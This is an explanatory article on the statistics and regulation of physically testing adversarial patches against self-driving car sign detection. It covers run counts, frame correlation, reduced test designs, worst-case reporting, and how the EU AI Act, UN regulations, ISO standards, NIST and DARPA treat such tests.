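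Even 16,520 runs would not justify 95% confidence in all 280 results at once. An attack with a true success rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of failing 59 times in a row. If ten combinations had that rate, there would be a 39% chance that the attack would fail all 59 runs in at least one of them. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the 280 combinations is a simple correction, but it raises the requirement to 169 runs per combination, or 47,320 in total.

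### Why frames are not extra runs

Frames from one run are not independent, because they share the same print, camera and usually the same light, and neighbouring frames are almost the same picture. A few runs can produce thousands of frames, but counting them does not avoid the need for these totals.

The vase experiment shows how strongly frames from the same recording can depend on one another. It tested four printed squares under 20 conditions, giving 80 recordings of 500 frames each. In 53 of the 80, the number of detections was either 500 or zero. A tester who treated 500 frames without a success as 500 independent trials would calculate an upper limit of 0.6% on the success rate. If the whole recording counts as one trial, the upper limit is 95%.

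Moving cameras produce more varied frames, so the truth for a drive lies somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians often approximate it with this formula:

effective number of trials = total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per run, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same run, from 0 for unrelated frames to 1 for identical outcomes. Ten runs of 200 frames give:

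| Correlation within a run | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 |

Even a weak correlation between frames makes the effective sample size much smaller than the number of frames. The frames are still worth keeping because they show where on the approach the patch works.

Runs made on the same day with the same print can also resemble each other. Sixty runs spread over six days, with a correlation of 0.2 between runs on the same day, give about as much information as 21 independent runs. If the attack never succeeds, the upper limit on its success rate is then about 13%, rather than the 5% that 60 independent runs would give. Remounting the pattern, using fresh prints and returning on different days therefore add more information than repeating the same drive.

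### Cutting the number of runs

No manufacturer is likely to make 16,520 runs for one kind of sign. Several test designs need far fewer, but each relies on an assumption in place of the runs it omits.

| Design | Runs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All 280 combinations, 59 runs each | 16,520 | Runs are independent |
| Partial factorial, 70 combinations | 4,130 | No weakness needs one exact mix of angle, light and pattern |
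| Simulation first, then the weakest 20 and a random sample | 1,239 | The simulator finds the weak conditions |
| Pooled model, four runs per combination | 1,120 | The effects of angle, light and pattern combine in a regular way |

A partial factorial design tests a planned subset of the combinations. In the example, testers can try every pattern once at every angle, which makes 70 combinations, and move the light level on one step each time the angle or the pattern changes. This tests every pattern at every light level at least once, and every angle at every light level at least twice. The design will detect a pattern that works whenever it is dark, or one that works at 30° in any light. But it includes only a quarter of the three-way combinations, so it would probably miss a pattern that works only at 30° in low sun, which is quite plausible because of glare.

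Simulation can cover all 280 combinations with little effort and show which ones to test by driving. Driving twenty of them 59 times each takes 1,180 runs. But the simulator may be wrong. Rebuilt scenes of the kind that Yuan and Zhang use were least accurate at long range, and results on a model car did not predict which detector was most at risk from a real wrapped car. The tester should therefore make another 59 runs in combinations drawn at random from the remaining 260. If the attack fails in all of these runs, its average success rate over the 260 combinations is probably below 5%. It could still succeed often in a single combination, which the random sample would have only a 23% chance of including.

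A pooled model uses every run to estimate several things at once. A common form is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + angle effect + light effect + pattern effect

This model estimates 19 numbers instead of 280 separate success rates. With four runs per combination, each light level is tested in 280 runs, each angle in 160 and each pattern in 112. Suppose a pattern succeeds in 2% of runs head-on in daylight, 10% head-on at dusk and 6% at 30° in daylight. The model predicts 26% at 30° at dusk. If glare makes the true figure 80%, four runs at that combination would probably reveal the problem, but the model might hide it again by smoothing over individual combinations, so the tester should also look at the raw results.

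The effect of the assumption is clearest when all 1,120 runs end without a successful attack. If all combinations have the same success rate, the upper limit on that rate is 0.3%. If one combination's rate gives no information about another's, each limit is based on only four runs and rises to 53%.

Recording the distance at which a car confirms a sign, instead of only whether it does, also gives more information per run. Suppose a car needs 15 m to stop and, over 20 runs, first confirms a patched sign at an average of 30 m, with a standard deviation of 4 m. If the distances follow a bell curve, the car would confirm the sign too late to stop about once in 10,000 runs. But a patch might delay detection slightly in most runs and prevent it completely in a few. That estimate would then be far too low, and 20 runs cannot rule out a complete failure rate of up to 14%.

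The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to stop early. Once an attack has succeeded often enough for the car to fail at one combination of angle, distance and lighting, further runs there only measure how bad the failure is. An attack that works half the time will usually succeed at least once in two or three runs. Testers need a long series of runs only where the defence seems to work.

### Report the worst condition as well as the mean

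Suppose a pattern is tested in 59 runs under each of four lighting conditions, and hides the object in none at midday, one at dusk, three in low sun and 12 at night. The mean attack success rate is 7%, but the rate at night is 20%. An attacker can often wait for dark, so the night figure is closer to the real risk. The mean is more suitable for conditions an attacker cannot choose, such as the speed of each passing car.

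Gupta and Passerone recommend replacing single figures with curves that show how performance falls as conditions worsen. They also recommend reporting collisions, emergency braking and processing delay. For the stop-sign test, the delay should be given in metres travelled as well as milliseconds.

The worst of many results will look worse than it really is, because it is partly due to chance. If the attack's true success rate were 5% in all 280 combinations and the tester made ten runs of each, about three combinations would show a rate of 30% or more by chance. The tester should repeat the worst combinations with new runs and report both sets of results.

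### What does European law require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must take measures "where appropriate" against threats that include adversarial examples, and must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article does not require a physical test or set any distances, angles, light levels or number of trials. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the European Commission is to encourage.

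Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to help address them through standards and measurement methods. Those standards are late, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

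Neither date makes Article 15 apply directly to cars. Annex I of the Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the EU's main vehicle regulations among the laws whose products follow their own approval rules, and most of the Act does not apply to those products. Since 27 July 2026, Article 109 has required the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain technical rules for vehicles with AI safety components. A physical test of patched signs could become part of vehicle approval this way, but only if the Commission includes one in those rules.

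The 2026 amendment adds Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world testing of AI in vehicles and other products of this kind, to check it against requirements that include Article 15. The article leaves the test conditions to a plan that the company and the authority must agree on first.

### UN rules and technical standards

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity and applies when a manufacturer seeks approval for a new type of vehicle. According to the compliance publisher The Art of Service, the manufacturer must test the vehicle and provide evidence that its security measures work against the identified risks. Whether anyone tests a sign with an adversarial patch therefore depends largely on whether the manufacturer's risk assessment includes one. The regulation has an annex of threats and countermeasures, but a workshop of national authorities concluded that it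 should not become a checklist (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022). This flexibility makes it easier to apply the rules to new attacks, but two approved cars may have gone through very different tests.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists it among the rules for type approval. The regulation includes physical track tests in which the car has to cope with obstacles and vehicles cutting in, but these tests use ordinary targets, not adversarial patterns. It relies on Regulation No. 155 for cybersecurity.

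Technical standards mostly describe how to organise the work. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a study of driving perception, draws on several of them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from setting requirements to building the argument that a system is safe, but it does not list physical attack tests. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network within stated limits. A tester could use either to plan an assessment, but neither specifies a range of angles or light levels for testing printed patterns.

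The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Studies of driving software, such as *AD²* (2026), cite it. The taxonomy helps testers describe attacks in comparable terms, but it does not provide a test procedure.

DARPA, the US military research agency, funded defences and shared tools for evaluating them through its GARD programme, which finished in 2024. The tools included software for running standard attacks and the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, and they made tests easier to repeat. Through a later programme, SABER, DARPA aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic exercises, including by physical means. This is the closest official equivalent to a live test of a complete system, but DARPA does not appear to have published test conditions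 or results that others could use.

| Rule, standard or programme | Does it specify physical tests of adversarial patterns over varied conditions? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, though it covers adversarial examples |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | No, the manufacturer chooses tests from its risk assessment |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No, its physical tests use ordinary targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No |
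| ISO/IEC 24029 series | No |
| NIST taxonomy | No |
| DARPA GARD | No, though it shared photographs of printed patches |
| DARPA SABER | Physical attacks are in scope, but no public protocol appears to exist |

A manufacturer can therefore comply with all the civilian rules in the table without driving a car past a printed adversarial pattern. Some manufacturers have probably run this test voluntarily, but a buyer cannot infer that from the approval.

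### Why are such tests rare?

The most obvious reason is the time required. At the commercial trial's pace, 30 runs for each of its 14 signs would take about 20 hours per car, or somewhat less if much of the trial's time was spent changing signs. The tester would have to accept changing light or return on many days. An indoor track with controlled lighting would avoid this, but the trial's researchers knew of no earlier study in their field that had used one and doubted it would reproduce outdoor conditions well enough.

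Testers may also have to pay for this work again after a software update, which can replace the detector or change the defence. Patterns computed against the old version may then be too weak to test the new one. Recordings of approaches to plain signs remain useful, but the adaptive patterns need to be recomputed, printed and filmed again.

Safety limits where and how fast anyone can test. A patched stop sign on a public road could mislead a passing car that isn't part of the trial. The commercial trial avoided this by using a rooftop and hiding its patterns from the surrounding roads, but the site's speed limit ruled out the higher speeds at which a late detection matters most. A closed test track allows realistic speeds but costs more. Yuan and Zhang give the danger and labour of repeated filming as reasons to rebuild scenes digitally.

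Publishing full test details informs buyers but can put current users at risk. After the commercial trial, the researchers told every manufacturer involved what they had found. As part of an agreement with the companies, the paper lists five possible car models without revealing which four the researchers tested. Outsiders therefore can't tell which car missed the patched stop signs or check whether its maker has fixed the problem. Publishing the print files would make the test easy to repeat, but would also give attackers a working pattern.

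Testers could compromise by publishing the protocol, the conditions and the number of successes in each, but giving the print files only to the manufacturer and an independent laboratory. The laboratory could then retest the patterns after each update. Manufacturers have little reason to agree unless approval depends on it, since a rival that skips the test has no failures to report.
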